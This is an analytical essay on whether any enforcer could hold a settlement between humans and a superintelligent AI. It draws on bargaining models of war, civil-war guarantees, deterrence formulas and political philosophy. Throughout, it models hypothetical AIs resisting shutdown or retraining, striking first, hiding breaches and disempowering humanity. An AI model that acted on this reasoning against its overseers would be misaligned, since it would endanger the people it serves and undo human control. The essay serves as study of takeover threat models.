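# Whether any enforcer could outrank both humanity and superintelligent AI

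## What an enforcer does and why a human–AI settlement might need one

A superintelligent AI would be an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task that matters for power. Nobody has built one. If somebody does, and its goals differ from human goals, the two sides might reach a settlement, which is an arrangement, written or not, that fixes what each party may do and keep. They may agree while neither can easily beat the other, but if one later grows far stronger, it could do better by breaking the terms. An enforcer is whatever would make such a breach fail or leave the stronger party no better off. It could be a powerful outsider, a group of insiders or a physical limit. According to one argument, an enforcer must be at least as strong as the strongest party to the deal, and nothing could outrank a superintelligence, in the sense of being able to overpower it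 whatever it does. If that is right, no promise between humans and such an AI could outlast the change in strength.

### Why parties fight when both would gain from a deal

The study of war between states gives the clearest account of what an enforcer is for. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly for both sides, including the winner. Because of those costs, there should be some division of the disputed thing that both sides prefer to fighting, roughly what each would expect to get from a war plus a share of the saved costs. Expecting to win does not explain why a side fights, since its rival could concede as much as the war would bring and both would avoid the damage.

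Fearon found two explanations that survive this objection. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and may have reason to bluff about them. Or the parties may face a commitment problem, in which one party cannot credibly promise to keep terms that it will later be able and tempted to break. He pictures two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without an effective sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealing often helps rivals cooperate, but it does not help here because the shooting would end their dealings.

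Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several seemingly different commitment problems share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, which can cause war even when each side knows everything about the other. In an invented example, humans and an AI share something worth 100 a year, and a war between them would permanently destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 40 a year to each, half of the remaining 80. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40, and they settle on 50 each.

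Next year the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent and stay there. War will then be worth 72 a year to the AI and 8 to humans, so the AI will accept nothing under 72, which leaves humans 28 at most. Humans can foresee this. If they fight now, they can expect 40 a year from then on. If they keep the peace, they get 50 in the first year and 28 or less in every later year. Even if the AI gave them the whole 100 in the first year, they would gain 60 over fighting, then lose 12 in each later year, and the gain would be gone by the end of the sixth year. Humans who care about the longer run do better to fight at once, while their chances are still even.

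Both parties would prefer a permanent split of 50 each. The AI would promise that today, since 50 beats the 40 it could expect from fighting now. But once it can get 72, it has no reason to keep the promise, and humans know this from the start.

By Powell's condition, patient parties go to war when the shift in the odds, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, exceeds the share that war destroys. Here the shift is 0.4 and the surviving share is 0.8, so the product is 0.32, which exceeds the 0.2 that war destroys. If the AI's chance of winning had risen only to 70 per cent, the product would have been 0.16, below 0.2. The AI would then have demanded 56, humans could have kept up to 44, and peace would have been better than war.

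These results slightly overstate the appeal of peace, because in Powell's model the declining party makes the offers and so keeps everything gained by avoiding war. In Fearon's version the rising party makes the demands, and the declining party gets only what it could win by fighting. With the same figures, humans would be left with 8 a year instead of 28, and even the smaller shift, to 70 per cent, would give them reason to fight now. In both versions the declining party can have reason to fight even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon writes that such a party "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown.

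The record of human wars only partly supports this formal model. Fearon's main case is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A Russian promise of future restraint in the Balkans would have been so hard to enforce that it was not worth proposing. Fearon does not claim that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and the political scientist Jack Levy's more cautious view that preventive motives are seldom enough on their own.

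In the example, an enforcer has to make an AI prefer a settlement worth 50 a year to a fight worth 72. It could impose a further loss of more than 22 a year on an AI that attacks, or it could cut the AI's chance of winning from 90 per cent to below 62.5 per cent, the point at which fighting is worth exactly 50. Most of the disagreement is about how strong the enforcer has to be, which cannot be determined from these figures. Fearon also points out that a rising state can avoid a preventive attack without an enforcer by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of compensating rivals for one's territorial gains as a way of doing this.

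### Goldstein's application to humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He expects the two sides to misjudge each other's strength and to face two sorts of commitment problems, which he calls power shifts and missing focal points.

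Goldstein bases his case for a power shift on how AI systems improve. Researchers have found that language models become more accurate in a predictable way as developers add data and computing power, and developers have strong financial reasons to keep adding both. Some abilities have appeared suddenly. AI systems may also come to do much of the work of improving AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. The findings on accuracy and sudden abilities come from measurements of actual models. Goldstein infers the change in military odds from these trends, which is difficult because, as he acknowledges, there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of victory. Powell's condition depends on the size of the shift, so nobody can currently say whether it would hold.

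The suddenness of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell recounts a result of Fearon's about rivals who bargain over something that itself confers strength, such as territory. If each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the rivals never fight, because the stronger side makes a series of demands that each leave the weaker side just short of wanting a war. A jump in the odds, like the one that comes with control of a mountain pass, can bring on a war. Goldstein infers that abrupt gains in AI ability are among the most dangerous. If the gains were gradual, humans would keep the peace, but the terms of their settlement would steadily get worse for them.

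Some bargains between humans and AIs would shift power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and an off-switch that humans control. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement also allows a little of the shift that humans fear, and an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes the weaker party. States have faced the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more.

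A focal point, in the economist Thomas Schelling's sense, is a conspicuous line that parties can converge on without negotiating, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. Goldstein argues that such lines keep wars limited. In his model each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one, while a side that goes all out against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and leaves the other with nothing. Neither side gains by going all out if it is sure the other will hold back, but a side does better to hold back only if it thinks the other will more likely than not do the same. Focal points supply that confidence. They usually need some symmetry, since one side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. Humans and AIs may lack that symmetry, because AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand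 inside human cities.

This obstacle may be less serious than the power shift, because Fearon thought a small number of states could easily handle a game of this kind by talking to each other. Humans and AIs could perhaps draw lines of their own if they can talk too, and some of Goldstein's remedies would draw such lines. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a physical territory, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a price list, which would state how many computing clusters would be lost in return for an attack on a given city. For power shifts, he proposes limiting how fast AI abilities grow. Talk alone would not solve that problem, because the parties in Powell's model already understand each other perfectly.

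Goldstein writes that models of strategic conflict lose their interest when AIs are dramatically stronger than humans, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. This limit on his analysis matters a lot for superintelligence. In the example above, if the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war destroys only 1 per cent of the prize, there is still a bargain that both sides prefer to war, but it gives humans between about 1 and 2 out of 100.

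### The prisoner's dilemma, and why no court can settle it

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein model the default relation between humans and AIs as a simpler game. They start from present law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI pursues goals of its own has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the state will back the company. An AI that can foresee this has reason to resist. Each side also has reason to make any attack decisive, because a surviving opponent can regroup and strike back. The payoffs are as follows.

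| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

AIs get more by attacking whether humans attack (1,000 instead of nothing) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). The same holds for humans, so both attack, and each ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein say the exact numbers are arbitrary and only their order matters. That order depends on assumptions, among them that attacking is better than having to defend. They grant that one could model the situation as a different game, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table is a demanding test case for a settlement, not an estimate of how likely a conflict is.

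Ordinary trade has the same structure. Without enforcement, a buyer who has received the goods gains by not paying, and a seller who has the money gains by not delivering. A court, as a neutral third party, removes that gain by making the defaulter pay. Salib and Goldstein argue that this would not work for a contract in which humans and AIs agree not to destroy each other. If an AI broke that contract by disempowering humanity, no working court would remain to hear the claim, and perhaps nobody would be left to bring it. They instead propose many small bargains, which would require legal rights for AIs that courts could enforce.

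Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which stand some chance of defeating humans but run a real risk in trying. AIs of high power could reliably overpower humanity, and may not need anything from humans or face any danger in attacking them. If an AI could win easily even against humans who fight back, it might prefer open conflict to peace, and it would gain nothing from an enforcer who held both sides to peace. It might still have accepted one earlier, while it had something to fear. They add that a superintelligent AI need not fall into the high-power class. Its time might be so valuable that it would benefit from leaving lesser tasks to humans even though it could do them better, an effect that economists call comparative advantage.

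Salib and Goldstein judged that humans could still reliably control present AI systems, though their example was GPT-4, by then an old model. They also record that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The forecasts they collect are for human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, and range from before 2029 (Sam Altman of OpenAI) to an even chance by 2047 (a survey of thousands of AI researchers).

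### Both sides need assurance

Humans can break promises too, and an AI would have good reason to expect it. Salib and Goldstein point out that if humans promised never to delete AIs or alter their goals, they would give up whatever the promise gave AIs, so a more generous promise would be more tempting to take back. Legislatures can repeal the laws they pass. Humans who expect AIs to overtake them also have a motive to strike while they still can, as the Greek historian Thucydides thought Sparta did when it feared a growing Athens. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first.

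An enforcer who reliably bound the AI would remove one of these motives. In the earlier example, humans would have no reason to fight today if they could count on 50 a year permanently. But they would still be tempted to attack, because in the table humans do best by attacking AIs that leave them alone. So the enforcer has to bind humans as well, and probably has to bind them first, while they could still win. That is harder than it would be if humans acted as a single party. In Salib and Goldstein's account, the company that owns an AI decides whether to shut it down and collects the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on anyone who might take the company's side, possibly everyone.

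### Mediators, monitors, guarantors and enforcers

Some of the jobs a third party can do in a settlement do not address the commitment problem. A mediator helps the parties find terms, like a diplomat who carries offers between two capitals but has no power to hold either to the result. A monitor watches and reports, like an inspector who counts missiles and publishes the count. Both reduce ignorance, which helps when the parties misjudge each other. Neither would have prevented the war in the numerical example, where humans and the AI knew every figure. An enforcer may still need a monitor, since it has to learn of a breach before it can respond.

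A guarantor goes further and promises to make the parties keep the settlement, as a great power does when it pledges to defend a small neutral country. The term "enforcer" is wider because an enforcer need not have promised anything. It includes Fearon's sheriff and the time lock on a bank vault, which keeps out both the manager and thieves.

Some settlements need no third party. A settlement is self-enforcing when each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, like an arrangement between two neighbours who mind each other's children every week and would both lose by stopping. Fearon worked out when a peace between armed rivals has this property, and the example can be adapted to show it. In the year when the odds are even, if whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, a first strike is worth 48 to either side, so a split of 50 each holds without an enforcer. If the first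 striker wins 65 per cent of the time, a strike is worth 52 to either side. Keeping both content would then take 104, and there are only 100 to share. A change in relative strength can also undo a self-enforcing settlement. The even split that held at even odds fails once the AI can expect 72 from a war.

Among these helpers, the guarantor has a particular weakness because its help is itself a promise. A power that has promised to defend its neutral neighbour may decide not to fight when the neighbour is invaded. The political scientist Barbara Walter's theory of how civil wars end centres on outside guarantees that the warring parties can believe. In a settlement with a superintelligence, the guarantor would need both the will to act and a means of acting that the AI could not easily defeat.

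## The argument that an enforcer must match the stronger party

A guarantor's promise would seem to be worth little if a superintelligence could easily defeat the guarantor. One might therefore conclude that a guarantor must be as strong as the party it polices. This argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A settlement holds only if breaking it does not pay.
2. Between parties of unequal strength, only a third party can ensure that breaking it does not pay.
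3. The third party must be at least as strong as the stronger of the two.
4. Nothing is as strong as a superintelligent AI.
5. Therefore nobody can guarantee a settlement between humans and a superintelligent AI.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but three of them need qualifying. People sometimes keep terms that they could profitably break, because they think the authority behind the terms deserves obedience. Unequal parties can also keep some settlements without an enforcer. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, the stronger AI would keep to a split that gave it the 72 it could expect from a war. So the weaker party needs a third party only if it wants better terms than its own strength could win. Finally, superintelligence is defined by ability, but an AI's strength also depends on the machines, money and allies it controls. A second superintelligence might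 be a match for the first.

None of this addresses the argument's main support, the claim that an enforcer must match the stronger party's strength. The classic source for that claim is an article about civil wars.

### Walter's conditions for a credible guarantee

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, asks why civil wars so rarely end through negotiation. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended in a bargain, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. The warring sides were often willing to talk. They held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars she studied and drafted at least a ceasefire in 94 per cent of those.

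Her explanation centers on disarmament. States that make peace keep their armies, so a state whose rival cheats is not much worse off than before the treaty. It can also strengthen its borders, find allies or cut off trade. The two sides in a civil war, however, have to merge into one country with one army, and each must hand in its weapons when no neutral police force exists to protect it. Disarming in small, matched steps only postpones the danger, since each side eventually becomes unable to defend itself and its enemy can wait until then to attack. Both sides can foresee this, and they often keep fighting even after they have agreed on everything else. In a human–AI settlement, the AI's growing strength would expose humans in the same way, even if they kept all their weapons.

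Walter argues that an outside power can solve the problem by making cheating less beneficial than complying. Its promise to enforce the treaty is credible if it meets three conditions. It must have its own interest in keeping the promise, such as an old colonial tie, an investment or an alliance. It must be willing to use force, and have enough of it to punish whichever side breaks the treaty. And it must be able to show its resolve, for example by stationing troops at borders and arms depots or by getting its government's approval for further action.

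Walter's first and third conditions concern the guarantor's will, and only the second concerns its strength. After stating the second, she gives four examples of guarantors with enough force: Syria in Lebanon, Britain in Zimbabwe, Ethiopia in Sudan and the United States in the Dominican Republic. She then writes, "Equal or greater force is necessary for any threat to effectively deter cheating," which is the argument's third premise almost word for word.

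### Enough force to punish, or enough to win

Walter's second condition and the sentence that follows it set different standards. Punishing a party that breaks a treaty requires causing it a loss that outweighs its gain, while matching that party in force requires being able to fight it to a draw or better. Walter doesn't show how one standard leads to the other. The gap is hard to see in her examples because, by her account, each guarantor was much stronger than the country it was policing and could have met either standard.

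Military strategists describe this difference as one between deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm after a breach, and deterrence by denial, which makes the breach fail. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) describes denial as having enough force at or near the likely point of attack to make victory impossible or difficult. The defender hurts the attacker while defending and does not rely on a counter-attack. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, distinguishes the two by their targets. Denial disrupts the attacker's military forces, which raises the chance of beating it back, while punishment damages what its civilians value, which raises the harm it suffers for attacking. Both work before any fighting starts because a potential attacker takes them into account, as *Beyond deterrence* (2023) notes of denial.

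Denial comes closer than punishment to the requirement in Walter's sentence, because the defender has to defeat an actual attack, while punishment does not require it to win anywhere. Even so, a defender using denial can be weaker overall if it is strong enough at the one place that matters, and The American Interest notes that small states have favoured denial.

A threat may need little force to work, as in a bank robbery that Daniel Ellsberg described in his 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (published 1968). An elderly woman in New York put a glass of colourless liquid in front of a bank teller, with a note claiming that it was acid and that she had two men with her. She could not have overpowered the bank, which had about ninety customers in it. The teller did not know whether the threat was real, but he handed over $3,420 rather than risk acid in his face.

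Walter's sentence can be defended in two ways. One is that a guarantor has to survive a breach to punish it, so a party strong enough to destroy the guarantor first, or to shield itself afterwards, has little to fear. This is a serious point about superintelligence, but it means strength matters only because it affects how likely and how painful the punishment is.

The other defence starts from what the weaker party needs. Walter notes that a disarmament plan that is 95 per cent safe may look acceptable on paper, but the people who would have to disarm often find even a small chance of attack too high. Punishing a massacre does not bring back the dead, so they want someone who can prevent an attack, which usually takes more force than punishing one. Humans would have the same reason to prefer prevention if an AI's breach could kill or permanently disempower them. A guarantor could therefore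 have enough force to make the AI comply but not enough to persuade humans to sign.

### How likely punishment has to be

A short formula gives the condition under which a threat of punishment deters. Let E be what a party gets by complying, and S what it gets from a breach that goes unpunished. If it breaks the terms and somebody punishes it, it ends up with minus P. Suppose that punishment follows a breach with probability p. A breach is then worth (1 − p)S − pP on average. The party does at least as well by complying when E is no smaller than this, which rearranges to:

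p ≥ (S − E) / (S + P)

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, calculates it for the bank teller using made-up figures. The teller loses 20 by complying, nothing by resisting an empty threat, and 100 by resisting a real one. The teller should therefore hand over the money if the chance that the threat is real exceeds one in five. The same formula applies to a guarantor's threat, since the guarantor is trying to make a party keep to its terms, just as the robber was trying to make the teller pay.

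Suppose a party gets 60 from complying, 100 from an unpunished breach and minus 100 from a punished one. The threat of punishment deters it if the chance of being punished is above 40 divided by 200, or 20 per cent, so a guarantor that punished one breach in four would deter it. If the payoff from an unpunished breach rose to 1,000, as it might for an AI that could take control of most of the world's resources, the threshold would rise to 940 divided by 1,100, or about 85 per cent. The guarantor would be no weaker than before, but punishing one breach in four would no longer deter the party.

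The guarantor's strength does not appear in the formula and matters only through p and P. A strong guarantor that is reluctant to intervene may give a low p, so equal force is not sufficient either. In principle, a weaker guarantor could do better if its response were hard to prevent and hard to call off. The figures below show how other changes move the threshold.

| Case | E | S | P | Chance of punishment needed |
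|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| Larger prize for a breach | 60 | 1,000 | 100 | 85% |
| Larger prize, harsher punishment | 60 | 1,000 | 3,700 | 20% |
| Larger prize, better terms for the party | 800 | 1,000 | 100 | 18% |

Denial reduces what a party can expect to gain from an attempt. If a defence stopped nine attempts in ten, and a failed attempt gained the party nothing, a prize of 1,000 would be worth 100 on average, and a 20 per cent chance of punishment would again be enough to deter the party. Without any punishment, the defence would have to stop 94 attempts in 100 for the party to do as well by complying.

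In some cases no threat of punishment works. An AI that would still have 70 after the worst punishment anyone could inflict, against 60 for complying, would break the terms even if punishment were certain. This is the strongest form the argument about superintelligence can take within the model. A superintelligence might be able to hide a breach, which lowers p, protect what it values, which lowers P, and gain a great deal, which raises S. Together these effects could make deterrence impossible. Their size depends on the particular AI and enforcer, and cannot be inferred from the premise that an enforcer must be at least as strong as the AI.

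The model also assumes that the party cares only about average results and that everyone knows the payoffs. Casselman cautions that nobody can measure payoffs this precisely. This uncertainty would matter a great deal to humans. If they thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the AI's prize was 1,000 instead of 100, a guarantor that punished one breach in four would leave them with a 10 per cent chance of a breach, and Walter's rebels turned down plans that looked safer than that.

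Another difficulty, which Ellsberg thought was inherent in threats, is that carrying out a threat usually harms whoever made it, so the other side has reason to doubt it. He listed ways to reduce this doubt, such as making an irrevocable commitment or putting up something one would lose by backing down. The problem would be severe for a guarantor facing a superintelligence, since punishing the AI might mean fighting it. Walter's conditions about self-interest and resolve address the same doubt, because they make punishment more likely to follow a breach.

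### What happened in 41 civil wars

Walter tested her theory on every civil war that ended between 1940 and 1990, by her definition, and graded outside guarantees by how much the guarantor had committed. For a weak guarantee, the guarantor's leader or a direct emissary had to promise publicly, during the negotiations, to intervene if the treaty broke down. A moderate guarantee also required at least 500 soldiers on the ground before the parties began to carry out the terms, and a strong one required at least 10,000.

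| Guarantee | Decisive victory | Lasting settlement | Settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 2 | Colombia 1958, Yemen 1970 |
| Weak | 0 | 1 | Sudan 1972 |
| Moderate | 0 | 3 | Dominican Republic 1965, Zimbabwe 1979, Nicaragua 1989 |
| Strong | 0 | 2 | Lebanon 1958, Lebanon 1976 |

All six wars with a guarantee ended in a settlement, and 33 of the 35 without one ended in victory for one side. If a guarantor needed matching force on the spot, the weak and moderate guarantees should have failed. In Sudan, the guarantee was a personal promise by the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, that the returning rebels would come to no harm. In Nicaragua, it was 260 unarmed United Nations peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers. Walter accepts that a moderate-sized force could not have put down a determined attack. She thinks it deterred one because the guarantor had publicly committed itself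 and would have lost face by leaving.

A defender of Walter's sentence about equal force could reply that the guarantor's whole army counts, including the troops that stayed at home. The record would then fit her claim well, since she describes the guarantors of four of the five countries as stronger than the parties they policed. But the table could not test the claim, because it compares large commitments with small ones, all or nearly all of them made by powers that could have sent more. None of the six is a clear case of a guarantor that one of the parties could have overpowered, and a guarantor of a settlement with a superintelligence might be in that position.

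Colombia and Yemen are exceptions to the premise that only a third party can make a settlement hold. In both wars the leaders had no organised armies. Armed peasants did the fighting in Colombia, and in Yemen the royalists had to negotiate with tribal sheikhs before each large operation. So neither side had an army to disband, and neither could launch a surprise attack on the other. Once the leaders had agreed on terms, they bought the loyalty of the Colombian generals or the Yemeni tribes. Colombia's two parties also split political posts equally and took turns at the presidency. Walter thinks these exceptions support her theory, because the danger that guarantors protect against was absent. They also show that removing a party's ability to attack can take the place of a guarantor.

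Military stalemate was the only other condition associated with success once talks had begun. Walter suggests that evenly matched sides are harder to surprise and can expect a fairer share of power afterwards. This fits the idea that inequality between the sides creates the need for an enforcer, but only five of the wars reached a stalemate, three of which ended in settlements.

### Strong terms and weak guarantors

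Walter also found that treaties tended to protect each side more when the outside guarantee was weaker. Sudan had the weakest guarantee and some of the most detailed protections. The south got its own regional government and enough tax revenue to run it without help from the richer north, and northerners and southerners shared the army's southern command equally. Lebanon had the largest outside forces, and its treaties contained few protections. The 1958 settlement, backed by 14,000 American troops, created a cabinet of two government and two opposition leaders. The 1976 settlement covered only military and security matters and relied on a large Arab force. Nicaragua fell between these cases. The Contra rebels received 23 self-governing zones covering a fifth of the country, while a Sandinista commander stayed at the head of the army after his party lost the election.

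The deterrence condition may explain this pattern. A side that keeps soldiers, revenue and a share of office gains more from complying, and its rival gains less from attacking it. Both changes reduce how likely a guarantor must make punishment to deter violations. Walter doubts that such terms can replace a guarantor entirely. In the Nigerian civil war, the government offered the Ibo an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas. With no outside guarantor, the Ibo still feared persecution, and the offer failed.

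The pattern rests on few cases, and Walter's accounts of one of them conflict. The article says that the Dominican settlement had extensive power-sharing, but *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (Walter 1997), a policy paper from the same year, lists it as one of only two signed settlements with no specific power-sharing arrangements. If the paper is right, a moderate guarantee worked there without strong internal terms. *Committing to Peace* (Walter 2001), a book on civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992, again reports that stronger outside guarantees tend to go with weaker power-sharing.

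### How much six cases can show

Six successes out of six are not decisive, because a guarantee that worked only 61 per cent of the time would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. The weak grade rests on a single war, and a method that works half the time would have an even chance of matching that record. Because no guarantee failed, the table cannot show whether strong ones work better than weak ones.

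The way Walter sorted the cases also helps explain the perfect record. She counted a massive outside force as a guarantee, rather than an imposed settlement, if it brought peace, so a force of that size that failed to bring peace could not have entered the strong group. In Chad, the 1979 accord relied on a neutral force from Guinea, Benin and Congo. The force did not arrive on schedule, the new government collapsed within months, and Chad is one of the 35 wars without a guarantee. So is Laos, where outside forces withdrew after the ceasefire and the fighting resumed. There are good reasons to class an unkept promise as no guarantee, but the table then shows how well guarantors did when they kept their word and leaves out how often they broke it.

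Guarantors may also pick wars that would have ended anyway. To check this, Walter looked only at the 17 wars in which the sides negotiated. All six with guarantees reached settlements, compared with two of the eleven without. She also looked at when peace broke down. In Uganda in 1985, the parties agreed to share power and build a joint army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the proposed peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms. This is some evidence that guarantees helped secure peace, but Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the peace to fail.

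Walter's later work loosened the claim. The policy paper uses a stricter list of 29 wars and leaves out both Lebanese wars as too small, which removes the two cases with strong guarantees. The book says negotiations "almost always" succeeded when a third party helped enforce or verify the terms, where the article had said "always". Verifying that soldiers have gone home takes far less force than enforcing terms, and the article had concluded that observers without military backing would do little good. Scholars have also challenged her on whether guarantees need force behind them at all, as in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, and later research on peacekeeping takes up the same question.

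Walter counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years. She chose that period because it is the most common measure in the field and shows whether a settlement survives the first general election. This is a low standard, since Sudan's civil war broke out again in 1983, eleven years after Haile Selassie's promise. Walter also counts a successful settlement in Lebanon in 1976, although historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990.

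A five-year test suits her theory better than it suits AI, because her guarantor has to protect the parties only until a new government and a new national army exist. A superintelligence would keep its advantage, so the guarantor of a settlement with it could never leave. If a settlement had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years, but a nearly two-in-three chance of collapsing within fifty.

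## An enforcer above both parties, and who would constrain it

A guarantor that could never leave would be a permanent government over both sides. If Walter is right about equal force, and only something at least as strong as a superintelligent AI could hold it to a settlement, the enforcer would have to rank above both humans and the AI for as long as the settlement lasted. Both would have to accept its decisions.

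### What it means to rank above a party

One party can rank above another in total strength, in strength at a particular place or moment, or in recognised authority. In 1939 the Soviet Union ranked above Finland in total strength, with far more people, factories and soldiers. A vault door ranks above a burglar only at the vault, and only until he brings a drill that can get through it. A football referee is physically weaker than most of the players, but they leave the pitch when he sends them off because they accept his authority.

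Ranking higher in one kind of power does not mean ranking higher in others. The United States was far stronger overall than North Vietnam but could not impose its terms there. Presidents who command armies comply with the rulings of courts that have only a few bailiffs.

The claim that nothing can guarantee a settlement with a superintelligence concerns the enforcer's total strength. An enforcer that is strong only in certain places has to guess where the AI will strike, and one that has only authority depends on the AI's willingness to obey. An enforcer stronger than both parties by a wide enough margin would not need to guess well or have their consent, but that same strength would leave neither party able to constrain it.

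### A sovereign that nobody can restrain

Political philosophers faced this problem when they argued about kings. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), held that people with no common power over them live in a state of war, and that agreements without force behind them are only words. He proposed that they all agree with one another to obey a sovereign. The sovereign is not a party to that agreement, so it cannot break it, and its subjects have no right to punish it. Hobbes knew that sovereigns could rule badly, but he thought civil war was worse. John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), replied that defenders of absolute rule took men for fools who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions.

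Whether the lion is a bad bargain depends on how likely it is to be faithful and how bad the alternative would be. In the earlier example, a settlement splits 100 a year evenly between humans and an AI, and fighting at once is worth 40 a year to each. Suppose they could appoint an enforcer stronger than either. It would keep the split at 50 each if faithful and take everything if not. Each side would expect to gain from accepting only if it thought the enforcer was more than 80 per cent likely to be faithful. If war destroyed four-fifths of the prize instead of one-fifth, fighting would be worth only 10 a year to each side, and the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. Hobbes, who wrote in the wake of the English Civil War, reasoned as though war were that destructive.

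Both sides have to be this confident, and what reassures one may alarm the other. An enforcer designed by humans alone might easily win the humans' confidence but not the AI's, because the AI would see it as the humans' weapon.

Locke wanted rulers to be subject to law, and he allowed the people to resist a ruler who betrayed their trust. Resistance can work against a king because he needs his subjects' taxes, soldiers and obedience. An enforcer strong enough to overpower a superintelligence might need nothing from anyone.

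### Who guards the last guard

The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), states the problem in general terms. It distinguishes the legal game, in which people choose only among the moves the rules allow, from the true game, in which they can also cheat. Enforcement succeeds when cheating is less attractive than keeping the rules. Guards play the true game too, so they can also cheat, and if every guard needs another guard, the chain has no end. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards.

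The condition for deterrence in the previous section, p ≥ (S − E) / (S + P), shows what could end the regress of guards. Nobody can punish the last guard, so p is zero and the condition becomes E ≥ S. The last guard must do at least as well by keeping the rules as by breaking them unpunished. Harsher penalties make no difference, since P has dropped out.

Hurwicz thought Juvenal too gloomy and offered several ways out, based on ordinary observation rather than formal evidence. Some guards, whom he called intervenors, have values that rule out corruption and enough power or public respect to discipline others. He thought such people rare but real, and said that well-functioning societies try to make them judges and rulers. Voters can remove officials who fail to control the police, while the police watch the voters. Three guards can form a ring in which each watches the next. Some devices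 need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by an unauthorised exit.

Self-interest can also motivate officials to police other officials. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials, many of whom wanted better posts, set up a sting operation that led to arrests and prosecutions.

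Most of these remedies would fail against an enforcer that outranked everybody. Voters and ambitious officials can control one another because each wants something that the others can withhold, such as office or promotion. Hurwicz says a ring of guards works only if watching a guard is enough to make it behave. Watching would not restrain a guard that could crush its watcher. Several AI systems of similar strength might check one another, and a device with no will of its own has no wish to cheat, but neither would be a single power above both parties. The only remedy left for a single power is the intervenor, which keeps the rules because it wants to. Hurwicz's examples are human judges. Colleagues and the public can observe a judge for decades before they promote her, and she can't overpower them afterwards.

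### Guardians that people have proposed

The boldest proposal for such a guard makes the superintelligence itself the enforcer. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described a "Sysop", short for system operator, which would run the physical world much as an operating system runs a computer. People could do as they liked, except that the system would not carry out an act that violated someone else's rights. This is the most extreme form of denial, because a breach would be impossible.

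Yudkowsky argued that the safety of a superintelligence depends on its motives. He called an AI "Friendly" if it is benevolent towards humans and wants to stay that way. He distrusted restraints that their designers called unbreakable, and wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He also doubted that a law could secure the right motives, because an inspector can check whether a self-replicating machine encrypts its own blueprint, but not whether programmers deceived themselves when they explained their aims to an AI. He objected to regulators, too, because "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process. The same objection applies to anyone who would build a Sysop.

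Yudkowsky later suggested that such a power might be temporary. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky 2008), he responded to the charge that he wanted a god to rule over everyone. He pictured a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He did not think he was entitled to program this into an AI, since it was only one human's guess, so the AI would decide when to leave. In a world with other superintelligent AIs, leaving might never be safe.

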